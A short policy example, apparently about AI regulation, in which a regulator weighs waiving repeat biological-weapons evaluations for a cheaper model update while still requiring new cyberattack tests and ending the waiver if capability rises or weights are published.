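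A developer with $10 billion in revenue wants to release an update four months after independent evaluators fully tested the previous version. The update runs on the company's own servers and scores no higher on the automated capability screen, but it costs a tenth as much to run. The regulator can reasonably waive another round of expert tests for biological weapons, since lower running costs don't make the model more capable in biology. It should still require new tests for cyberattacks, because an attacker could now run ten times as many agents for the same money. The waiver should end when the company next makes the model more capable or decides to publish its weights.
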